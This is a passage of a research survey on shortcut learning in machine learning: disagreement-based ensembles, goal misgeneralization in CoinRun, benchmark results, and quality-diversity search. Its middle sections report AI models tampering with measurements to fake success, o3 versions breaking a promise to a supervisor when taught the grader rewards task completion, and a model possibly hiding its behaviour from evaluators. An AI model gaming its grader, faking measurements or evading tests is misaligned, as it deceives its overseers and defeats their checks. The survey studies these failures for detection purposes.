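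An exhaustive list includes every near-optimal rule of the chosen type, but nobody can make such a list for a large neural network. In tests that included 20 real datasets, Nguyen and colleagues found that the method outperformed committees of randomly varied trees, particularly when the labels were moderately noisy. They measured how quickly accuracy improves with more labels and did not test whether the method exposes shortcuts under new conditions.

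### Looking at what candidates respond to

Inspection can make target labels unnecessary. Grad-CAM, a visualization technique, highlights the parts of an image that matter most to a model's answer. Lee and colleagues applied it to two heads trained on the joined digits and vehicles. On a training image that both heads labeled the same way, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. Someone who knows the vehicle is the intended feature can choose a head from this one image. Software could make the same comparison if the dataset records where each object is.

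This works when the intended feature and the shortcut occupy different parts of the image, as a bird and its background do. Like gradient penalties, it has trouble with features that share pixels, such as an object's color and outline. The person also has to know which part of the image should matter, and with some medical images even experts may be unsure.

### A choice between two pictures in CoinRun

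Inspection can also reveal a shortcut objective. A reward hypothesis is a guess at which situations earn reward, so a person can judge it by looking at situations to which it assigns high reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on CoinRun, a video game in which agents learn to run right instead of going for the coin.

They first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end. They then built a second agent with an early version of ACE:

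1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right end, which showed which situations earned reward. Each situation consisted of the last two frames and a marker for the agent's action.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, mostly moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward information there.
3. ACE compared the new images with the training data and produced two reward hypotheses. One rewarded reaching the right end, and the other rewarded getting the coin.
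4. A person looked at a high-scoring picture for each hypothesis and chose the one that showed the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent that skipped the person's choice and maximized the average of the two hypotheses. The table shows how often each agent got the coin on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins.

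| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The policy that always moves right, wherever the coin is, still runs into it in more than half the levels, so the standard agent probably collected most of its coins by accident too. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

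Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a more than fourfold improvement, because the ACE agent beat a policy of always moving right by 16.2 percentage points and the standard agent beat it by 3.6. The absolute gain is more modest, since the ACE agent's success rate was 12.6 points higher than the standard agent's and it still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels. Some of the gain may also come from practice, because the standard agent never trained on levels with randomly placed coins. A fairer comparison would have given it the same 100,000 extra steps, with a reward for reaching the right-hand end of the level.

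The experiment covers a single game with one well-known shortcut. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the paper does not explain how the algorithm arrived at the two hypotheses, so other researchers cannot repeat that step. Daniels and colleagues later published a version of ACE, but they tested it on classifiers, not game-playing agents.

Developers who already know about the problem have a simpler remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made agents pursue it much more often. This breaks the complete correlation, but someone has to suspect the shortcut and be able to build levels that contradict it. The ACE agent needed only unlabeled levels and one choice by a person, who did not have to know the two hypotheses in advance.

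### Using knowledge of the task

A developer who knows what the shortcut is can sometimes do without target labels. On the original Waterbirds benchmark, Daniels and colleagues trained one head on labels for the bird and the other on labels for the background. With D-BAT, average accuracy on birds was 89.6%, compared with 60.2% when both heads were trained on the bird labels. Because each head has its own labels, the developer also knows from the start which one predicts the bird.

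However, the two sets of labels differ only on the roughly 5% of training images that break the pattern. If the correlation were complete, the two sets would be identical, and calling one of them "background" would not change what the head learns. The knowledge would then have to be about the target data, such as which kinds of disagreement are possible there.

The measurement tampering experiment by Daniels and colleagues relies on this kind of knowledge. In one of its two datasets, short programs try to protect a diamond in a vault or steal it, and several measurements check whether the diamond is still there. A program can remove the diamond and also change the code that reports on it, so that every measurement looks good. The task is to tell these fake successes from real ones. The trusted training data contains no tampering, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" agree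 on every example.

On the untrusted target data, the two rules disagree only when the measurements look good and the outcome is bad. The intended classifier is therefore the one that outputs "no" on those examples, and the developer can identify it without any target labels.

The researchers compared ACE and DivDis with three methods designed for this task, using the diamond programs and a dataset of generated stories. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. ACE did better than DivDis on both datasets, by a larger margin on the stories. Both methods did better than the simpler baselines.

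A method that probes for evidence of tampering scored higher than both. It looks for untrusted examples in which some measurements are good and others bad, which shows that an attempt at tampering partly failed. It then trains a small classifier to tell these examples from trusted ones. This classifier is meant to detect successful tampering too. The method scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of it on the diamonds but not on the stories.

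ACE and DivDis do not use the evidence from failed attempts. Daniels and colleagues suggest that the two methods could therefore be useful against an agent skilled enough to leave no such evidence. That is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. Both methods also assume that nobody tampers when the outcome is good. If an agent sometimes hid good outcomes, "no" would not always be the right answer to a dispute.

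### Testing an objective by changing beliefs

A related technique starts with a single model whose objective is uncertain. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's outputs, and those scores determine its reward. The model may learn to do what its developers or users want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. These objectives lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what people want.

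Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate the two objectives by training copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and academic papers, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite style. The other party might be users or the leadership of OpenAI. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed, then give both copies the same coding tasks. The measure is

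gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the other party prefers it

If the copies use the style in 90% and 10% of their answers respectively, the gap is 80 points, which means the model follows the grader. The gap is negative if the model follows the other party and near zero if it follows neither.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), explains why the documents must set two parties against each other. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law requires a certain style. The model's written reasoning was that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted the style. The change in behavior therefore did not show which party the model was trying to please.

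To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because its training had not fully overcome an existing preference for the grader.

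The researchers then tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, this time using documents about honesty. In half of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and the leadership demanded honesty. The other half reversed these preferences. The models had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required, and the table shows how often they broke the promise.

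| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards task completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. The gap in favor of the grader also grew during training across 14 sets of coding tasks, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. These results come from one training run, so other runs may differ.

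The researchers choose both rules in advance, so this technique doesn't rely on training to discover a rival rule, but it also can't reveal an objective that nobody has thought of. A small gap is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, and models did not always recall the new beliefs during complicated tasks. A more capable model might also recognize that someone has implanted its beliefs and hide its usual behavior.

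### Acting without a choice

When there is no reliable way to choose between candidates, a system can try to satisfy several at once. The prudent agent in CoinRun, for example, earned half the reward for reaching the right end of the level and half for getting the coin. It got the coin 6.3 percentage points less often than the agent with the chosen hypothesis, but it needed no help from a person.

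Averaging is safer when the goals are compatible. In the measurement tampering task, an agent that maximized the average of "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" would get half the reward for faking the measurements, so tampering might be its best action if a good outcome were hard to achieve.

The system can instead act only where the candidates agree and refer other cases to a person. With an accurate bird classifier and a background classifier at a mix rate of 10%, the person sees 10% of the images, including every image that the background classifier gets wrong. The person's workload rises if the candidates also disagree for irrelevant reasons. If one candidate recognizes target images and reverses the shortcut's answers on them, the system would refer every image to the person. Deferral also misses errors that all the candidates share.

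### Disagreement as a warning

Deferral assumes that disagreement rises when the models become unreliable. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this on a world model, which predicts what a robot will see after each action. They used a simulated task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block, and trained three predictors that differed only in their starting weights and their samples of the training data. All three received features from the same frozen image network.

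Under familiar conditions, disagreement was a fair guide to difficulty. For predictions one step ahead, its rank correlation with the error in the block's position was 0.56. But planners often use predictions many steps ahead, and by 15 steps the correlation had fallen to 0.22.

The warning failed when the physics changed. The next table compares one-step predictions after each change with predictions from the same sequence of actions without the change. A value of 2 means the quantity doubled.

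| Change | Error in the block's position | Difference between prediction and next observation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the error almost tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in 2% of runs on this floor. The largest increase in disagreement, 13%, came from a change in lighting that did not affect the physics.

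This happened because the predictors did not use the block's motion, though they could have computed it from the three frames they received. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, the published version of the model became slightly more accurate on the slippery floor. Replacing them with earlier frames from a different run raised the error by 6% to 65%, depending on the predictor and the floor. In the training data, friction never varied and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current frame and action were almost enough to predict the next frame.

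Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not help, because its members can't disagree about something that none of them represents. Their argument is convincing for ensembles that differ only in their seeds and data samples, but they did not test models trained to disagree. The image features did contain some evidence of the slippery floor, so training the members to disagree might lead one of them to use it. That would probably require recordings of slippery floors as target data. A developer with such recordings could instead train the predictors on them directly, since each recording shows what happened next.

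The difference between prediction and observation was a better alarm, as the table shows, but it is available only after the robot has acted. It may come in time to stop a long plan, but not to prevent a single harmful action. The study used only one task and three predictors, trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model. Better-trained predictors could change how often an alarm goes off, although the published model also ignored the block's motion.

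## Results on image and text benchmarks

Disagreement training helps most on tasks where researchers deleted every training example that breaks the shortcut but supplied unlabeled target images that do break it. When some training examples break the shortcut, or when the data shift naturally, as when they come from a new hospital, the gains range from large to none, and simpler methods often do as well or better.

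### The benchmarks

| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut or change in conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | The background, which the dataset's makers pasted behind each bird |
| CelebA | Recognize an attribute of a celebrity's face, such as hair color | Another attribute, such as gender |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Words such as "never" and "nothing", which are common in contradictions |
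| Camelyon17 | Find tumors in images of lymph node tissue | A new hospital |
| CXR-14 | Find pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays | A chest drain, a sign that treatment has already begun |
| Office-Home | Name everyday objects | A new style of picture |
| ImageNet-A, -R and -C | Name objects from ImageNet's classes | Photographs that fool classifiers (A), artistic renditions (R) and artificially corrupted photographs (C) |

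Lee and colleagues made completely correlated versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, marked "CC", by deleting the training examples that break the correlation. The Waterbirds-CC training set, for instance, contains only waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, while the target data still contain every combination. For CelebA, they built four such tasks from different pairs of facial attributes. Daniels and colleagues used hair color and gender instead, so "CelebA-CC" scores from the two papers are not comparable.

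### Early results with a complete correlation

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on these tasks. In the CelebA-CC rows, the attribute to predict comes before the shortcut.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Random guessing | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 50.0 | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA-CC, open mouth / lipstick | 50.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
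| CelebA-CC, attractive / smiling | 50.0 | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA-CC, wavy hair / high cheekbones | 50.0 | 71.9 | 34.0 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA-CC, heavy makeup / big lips | 50.0 | 23.0 | 49.3 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI-CC | 33.3 | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

Just Train Twice and Group DRO need exceptions to the shortcut in the training data, so their weak results are expected. DivDis also had extra information from unlabeled target examples and 16 target labels. It was beaten only on wavy hair, the task where ordinary training already did best. A diversity penalty may help mainly when training would otherwise follow the shortcut, and may do harm in other cases.

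The size of DivDis's gain on Waterbirds-CC is uncertain, ranging from 40 to 75 points depending on which figures are compared. Ordinary training scored 7.0% here, but a pair of ordinarily trained networks scored 34.8% in another experiment in the same paper. Benoit and colleagues measured 30.1% for ordinary training and 70.5% for DivDis. The task also suits DivDis unusually well because its target data have a mix rate of 50%, exactly the rate at which bird and background are statistically independent, according to Daniels and colleagues.

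*Agree to Disagree* reports similar gains on shortcuts planted by the researchers. When each digit's color matched its label in the training data, ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy on randomly colored digits, close to chance for ten classes, while D-BAT reached 90.2%. D-BAT reached 73.3% on the joined digits and vehicles, which is less impressive because a network in the experiments by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues reached 95.4% from the vehicles alone.

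The methods recover less when there are more than two features. Lee and colleagues returned to the collages of four image blocks and compared DivDis with the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues. The table shows the best accuracy that any member reached on each block.

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
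| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models, larger images | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| DivDis, 4 heads, larger images | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |

DivDis needed fewer models than the gradient penalty, but it also received unlabeled collages in which the four blocks varied independently. The gradient penalty had no such data, yet with up to 96 models it did better than DivDis on the CIFAR-10 block of the original small images. On images twice as wide and high, it found only the digits, probably because the gradients had to cover four times as many input values. It also failed when the models shared most of their weights.

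DiffDiv, which generates the images its models are meant to disagree on, gives weaker results. On CelebA photographs with pale skin as the shortcut, at most 9% of its 100 models switched to another feature, compared with 14% when Scimeca and colleagues used real images. Accuracy also dropped. With the penalty that made the most models switch, average accuracy on images like the training data fell from 86% to 65% on CelebA, from 92% to 82% on the other face dataset, and from 100% to about 78% on the drawn shapes.

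The count of switched models may also overstate how well the method works. A model counts as relying on whichever feature gives it the highest test accuracy, even if that accuracy is poor. On the neglected features, the ensembles' accuracy rose by an average of 0.5 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset and penalty. The researchers set the strength of each penalty using images with uncorrelated features, which a developer facing a complete correlation would not have.

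### New hospitals, chest drains and picture styles

Natural changes are a better test of practical value, and the strongest result is on Camelyon17. In *Agree to Disagree*, ordinary training classified 80.3% of images from the test hospital correctly. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabeled images from that hospital and 88.8% with unlabeled images from another one. DivDis reached 90.4% with unlabeled images from a hospital outside the training data. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with five other methods that also learn from unlabeled images. The best of them, NoisyStudent, reached 86.7%, so DivDis's gain does not come from the extra images alone.

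D-BAT's gains were smaller on the other natural benchmarks. On Office-Home, it raised accuracy from 50.4% to 51.1% when the unlabeled images came from the test style, but did not raise it when they came from another style. Averaging two ordinary networks gave 52.0%. On the original Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete, D-BAT raised average accuracy from 86.0% to 88.7%.

Lee and colleagues measured how well each model ranked chest X-rays with pneumothorax above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For patients without a drain, DivDis scored 0.737, compared with 0.717 for ordinary training and 0.721 for a semi-supervised method that used the same unlabeled images. For patients with a drain, DivDis scored slightly lower than ordinary training (0.902 against 0.904). So the selected head probably relied a little less on the drain. But the researchers had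 picked the unlabeled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which a developer can do only after discovering the shortcut.

### A comparison under the same conditions

Daniels and colleagues ran ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six completely correlated datasets. Three were synthetic, and the others were Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a two-class version of MultiNLI-CC. They tested mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with three random seeds per configuration. Their main score counts accuracy on both the intended feature and the shortcut, because the aim is to learn each as a separate rule. They used test labels to decide which head to score on which feature.

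As theory predicts, each method did best at the mix rates that suit its loss. D-BAT had low median accuracy at every rate. The researchers attribute this to datasets where neither feature is much simpler than the other. On the three realistic datasets, ACE with a bound of 50% had the best or nearly the best worst-group accuracy at most mix rates.

They also tested the original Waterbirds. The ± figures show the variation between runs.

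| Method | Average accuracy, bird (%) | Average accuracy, background (%) | Worst-group accuracy, bird (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, 10% bound | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

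ACE's worst-group accuracy is 3.2 points higher than that of DivDis, but this gap is smaller than the variation between DivDis runs, so we can't rank the two methods from this table. They differ much more clearly on the background. ACE produced one head for the bird and another for the background, while DivDis produced a good bird classifier and a mediocre background classifier. ACE's pair is more useful to a developer who wants to find out what the shortcut is.

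D-BAT's average of 60.2% is far below the 88.7% in its own paper. Daniels and colleagues gave each D-BAT model half the batch size and half the training time, so that the total matched the other methods. They also used a penalty weight of 0.15, chosen on Waterbirds-CC, although much smaller weights had often worked in the original experiments. The low score therefore probably reflects these settings more than D-BAT's potential. Still, a user without target labels has no reliable way to find better settings.

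### Simpler methods and the labels used for tuning

On the original Waterbirds, plain reweighting by group and Group DRO both reach about 90% worst-group accuracy, compared with 70.9% for ACE. Disagreement training is a poor substitute for these methods when the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut and labels that identify them.

Group labels can also be used to tune a method's settings. Lee and colleagues compared tuning by worst-group accuracy, which requires these labels, with tuning by average accuracy, which does not. Learning from Failure, like Just Train Twice, gives extra weight to examples on which a biased model does poorly.

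| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| DivDis | 85.6 | 81.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

Without group labels, DivDis performs best of the three methods on both datasets. With group labels, it is slightly behind Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and 26 points behind on CelebA. Much of the apparent success of the two reweighting methods therefore depends on group labels, even though they do not use these labels during training itself.

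Lee and colleagues propose tuning DivDis with held-out source data alone. This worked on these two benchmarks, but Daniels and colleagues found that it fails when the correlation is complete. Across five completely correlated datasets, the source loss of DivDis had almost no relation to its test error, and for ACE a lower source loss went with a higher test error. The results may differ because the original Waterbirds and CelebA include exceptions to the pattern, unlike the completely correlated versions. Daniels and colleagues instead use the sum of the loss on held-out source examples and the disagreement loss on held-out target examples. For ACE, this sum tracked test accuracy almost perfectly.

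When the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in the training data, the main simple alternative to DivDis is to collect a few target labels and retrain the last layer. DivDis with four target labels beat this method with 128, even when the researchers chose the labeled images at random instead of by disagreement. But DivDis also used unlabeled target images, which retraining did not, so the comparison does not isolate the value of disagreement. A fairer test would train a semi-supervised method on the same images and then retrain its last layer.

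### Results at ImageNet scale

Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED) makes models disagree on hard training images. Rubinstein and colleagues tested it on networks trained to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet-A when the ensemble averages its members' predictions.

| Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) | 5 models | 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble, different seeds | 39.9 | 38.8 |
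| Plain ensemble, different hyperparameters | 39.9 | 42.5 |
| DivDis | 36.3 | – |
| D-BAT | 37.8 | – |
| SED | 43.0 | 50.6 |

Five models trained with DivDis or D-BAT did slightly worse than a single ordinary model, which scored 37.9%, and clearly worse than a plain ensemble. SED beat all of these, and its lead grew with the number of models. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, SED scored 48.7% with five models and 53.8% with 50, compared with 44.7% for a single model. The gain on corrupted photographs was only about two points.

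The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. All the ensembles shared a frozen network and trained only its last two layers. D-BAT's models were also trained simultaneously, which *Agree to Disagree* had found unstable. The result still shows that these penalties do not carry over to a large, varied dataset without changes.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

The detection results and the accuracies above come from different SED ensembles. The task is to tell ordinary ImageNet photographs from corrupted ones or from images in two other collections, iNaturalist and OpenImages. In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Confidence" uses the highest class probability, averaged over the members, and "diversity" uses the Predictive Diversity Score.

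| Ensemble of five and score | Slight corruption | Severe corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, confidence | 0.619 | 0.835 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Different hyperparameters, confidence | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Different seeds, diversity | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| D-BAT, diversity | 0.599 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| SED, diversity | 0.681 | 0.894 | 0.977 | 0.941 |

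SED has the best score in every column, but the ensemble that detected corruption best had an accuracy of 1.0% on ordinary photographs, so a developer would need another model for classification. The SED ensemble for iNaturalist and OpenImages kept an accuracy of 82.9%, compared with about 85% for the others, but it was only slightly better than D-BAT at detection.

Disagreement was a poor signal in the plain ensemble. Xia and Bouganis (2022) explain why in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five networks with different seeds on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images. On the same scale, detection averaged 0.835 using disagreement, 0.860 using a single network's uncertainty, and 0.881 using the average uncertainty of all five. Their measure of disagreement is high only when members are confident in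 different answers, and members are usually unsure about unfamiliar images.

The exception was a set of images selected because a trained network had been confident about them, where disagreement between members was the best signal. Hidden shortcuts also cause confident errors, so this result is more relevant to them than the overall average, as long as the members do not share the shortcut.

### Averaging many shortcuts

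A diverse ensemble can do better under new conditions even if no member follows the intended rule. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives this explanation. Suppose five models follow five different shortcuts in a two-class task, each shortcut is right on 70% of target images, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right on 84%. If each shortcut is right on only 40%, the vote is right on 32%, which is worse than any single member. Combining the models therefore helps if most of the shortcuts are still right on most target images.

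The ImageNet results fit this explanation. SED beat the plain ensembles when Rubinstein and colleagues averaged predictions, but only matched the strongest plain ensemble when they used oracle selection to pick the best member. If one of SED's members had found a much better rule, oracle selection should have revealed it. The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* also found that combining randomly seeded networks gave much better features for unfamiliar images than training one large network with more parameters.

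*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) averages many simple classifiers by design. It freezes an ordinarily trained network and replaces the last layer with these classifiers. Each classifier has one *prototype* per class, a point in the network's feature space, and favors the class whose prototype is nearest to the image. The classifiers train one after another on different class-balanced samples of held-out images. A penalty on the absolute inner product between prototypes of the same class pushes each new prototype away from the earlier ones. The reasoning for averaging the classifiers' probabilities is that when one classifier fails on a subgroup, others will probably succeed.

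Across nine datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, this method often had better worst-group accuracy than the previous best methods. It does not require information about which subgroup an image belongs to. But it learns from labeled held-out images that contain exceptions to the shortcut, so these results are little evidence that it would work when the shortcut always matches the label.

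Averaging does not explain every result. On Camelyon17, the better of D-BAT's two models reached 93.1% and their average 91.9%. With unlabeled images from another hospital, the figures were 88.8% and 85.9%. One model had evidently learned a better rule, and averaging it with the other lowered accuracy. The loss can be larger when the shortcut is completely correlated with the label, because averaging a bird classifier with an equally confident background classifier gives no clear answer when the two disagree. Readers can distinguish these cases when a paper reports both the best member and the average.

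### Language and vision-language models

Results for large models are sparse. Apart from the negative results on text generation in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, the text experiments test small models on classification. Daniels and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 language model, for MultiNLI, and models with about 350 million and one billion parameters to detect measurement tampering.

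*Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested varied training data, instead of varied models, for vision-language models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) on questions that exposed many kinds of spurious correlation, and held out other kinds for testing. As the share of these spurious-correlation questions in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, both models improved on the held-out kinds but got worse on ordinary questions. The researchers suspect that the models partly learned a new shortcut from the fine-tuning data.

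## How novelty search and MAP-Elites work

Unlike disagreement training, which adds a term to a loss, quality-diversity search uses an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes randomly altered copies of some of them (*mutation*), tests the copies and selects the parents of the next generation. It usually selects the solutions with the highest *fitness*, a score for how well a solution does the task. The algorithm needs a way to run and score solutions, but it doesn't need gradients.

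### A maze that misleads the search

Selecting the fittest candidates can fail badly. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious fitness score is how close the robot is to the goal when time runs out. But the maze has dead ends that stop just short of the goal, behind a wall. A robot in one of these dead ends scores well, while a robot that starts along the real route scores worse at first because the route leads away from the goal. Selection therefore removes the robot on the real route, and the population collects in the dead end.

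Lehman and Stanley call a problem *deceptive* if a reasonable algorithm that follows the objective is unlikely to reach that objective in a reasonable time. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where you can't free your fingers by pulling them apart and first have to push them together.

Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the objective and selects for new behavior:

1. Run each robot and record a *behavior descriptor*, a few numbers that summarize what it did. In the maze, this is the position where it stopped.
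2. Find the k most similar behaviors in the current population and in an *archive* of earlier robots.
3. Score the robot by its average distance to those k neighbors.
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the robot to the archive.
5. Use the highest-scoring robots as parents, and repeat until some robot happens to reach the goal.

The score in step 3 is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μ_i), summed over the k nearest neighbors μ_i

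For the maze, dist is the squared distance between two end positions. Suppose three earlier robots stopped in a dead end at (9, 1), (9, 2) and (8, 1), the goal is at (10, 2) behind a wall, and k is 2. A new robot that stops at (8, 2) has squared distances of 1 and 1 to its two nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 1. Another that stops at (2, 6) has squared distances of 61 and 65, so its novelty is 63. The first robot has higher fitness because it is two units from the goal, but novelty search favors the second. Without the archive, the population could drift back to places it had already explored and score them as new.

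Lehman and Stanley compared the two kinds of selection with random selection, using the same evolutionary algorithm and 40 runs for each.

| Parents selected by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than chance. On the medium maze, both this method and novelty search always succeeded, but novelty search was about three times faster and produced networks with fewer connections (25 on average, compared with 67).

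Novelty search's success depends on the maze being enclosed. The walls limit where a robot can stop, so it has to learn to steer around obstacles to reach new places. When the researchers removed two outer walls, robots could keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based search solved it in 2.

The choice of descriptor also matters. A descriptor of 400 numbers, which recorded the robot's position 200 times during a run, did not significantly slow the search. A coarse descriptor that recorded only which of 16 squares the robot stopped in made the search about three times slower, but the search still solved the hard maze. Searching with a descriptor that recorded only the distance to the goal did much worse, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs. This descriptor treats robots equally far from the goal as identical,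 even if they are on opposite sides of it, so the search can throw away a robot on the right route because another robot is equally far away in a dead end.

### One champion per cell

Novelty search keeps whatever is new, regardless of quality. Building a collection of good solutions requires some competition on quality, but competition across the whole population brings back the original problem. A later version of novelty search therefore compares each solution's performance only with that of solutions that behave similarly. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) retells an analogy for this restriction, in which bacteria should not have to race against bears.

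Mouret and Clune's own algorithm, MAP-Elites, does this more simply. The user chooses a measure of quality and a few behavior dimensions, and divides those dimensions into a grid. Each cell stores the best solution found so far with that behavior, its *elite*. After filling some cells with random solutions, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random.
2. Make an altered copy of its elite.
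3. Run the copy, and measure its quality and behavior.
4. Store the copy in the cell for its behavior if that cell is empty or the copy is better than the current elite. Otherwise discard it.

For example, a search for fast robots might use two dimensions, height and weight, each split in half. This gives a grid of four cells, two of which start out filled. The numbers are the robots' speeds.

| New robot | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy |
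|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 5 | empty | empty | 2 |
| Tall, light, speed 4 | 5 | empty | **4** | 2 |
| Tall, heavy, speed 3 | 5 | empty | 4 | **3** |
| Short, light, speed 4 | 5 | empty | 4 | 3 |

The first newcomer enters an empty cell. The second replaces a slower robot in its cell. The third is faster than the tall, heavy elite, but the algorithm discards it because it competes only with the short, light elite, which is faster still. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that kept the two fastest robots overall would have dropped the heavy robot when the first newcomer arrived and never improved it.

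Some cells may stay empty permanently. A robot of a certain height and weight may be physically impossible, or the search may fail to find one.

Keeping weaker solutions can also help find the best one. Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina, using a grid that sorted the networks by how modular they were and how much wiring they used. In 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites found better networks than an algorithm that selected only for performance. The researchers traced the ancestors of four elites and found that the lines of descent often passed through distant parts of the grid. A mediocre solution in one cell can be a *stepping stone* to an excellent one in another. Mouret and Clune describe these experiments as preliminary.

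### Coverage, QD-score and what they hide

In the example above, coverage (the share of cells filled) rises from 50% to 75%, and the QD-score (the elites' total quality) rises from 7 to 12.

Coverage doesn't measure quality. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, ran MAP-Elites on a maze with many possible routes, using a grid of 1,024 cells that recorded which way the robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run. In three of the 20 runs, the grid was full, but many of its robots had only driven around inside the main trap. The problem did show in these runs' QD-scores, which were 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, while most runs scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000.

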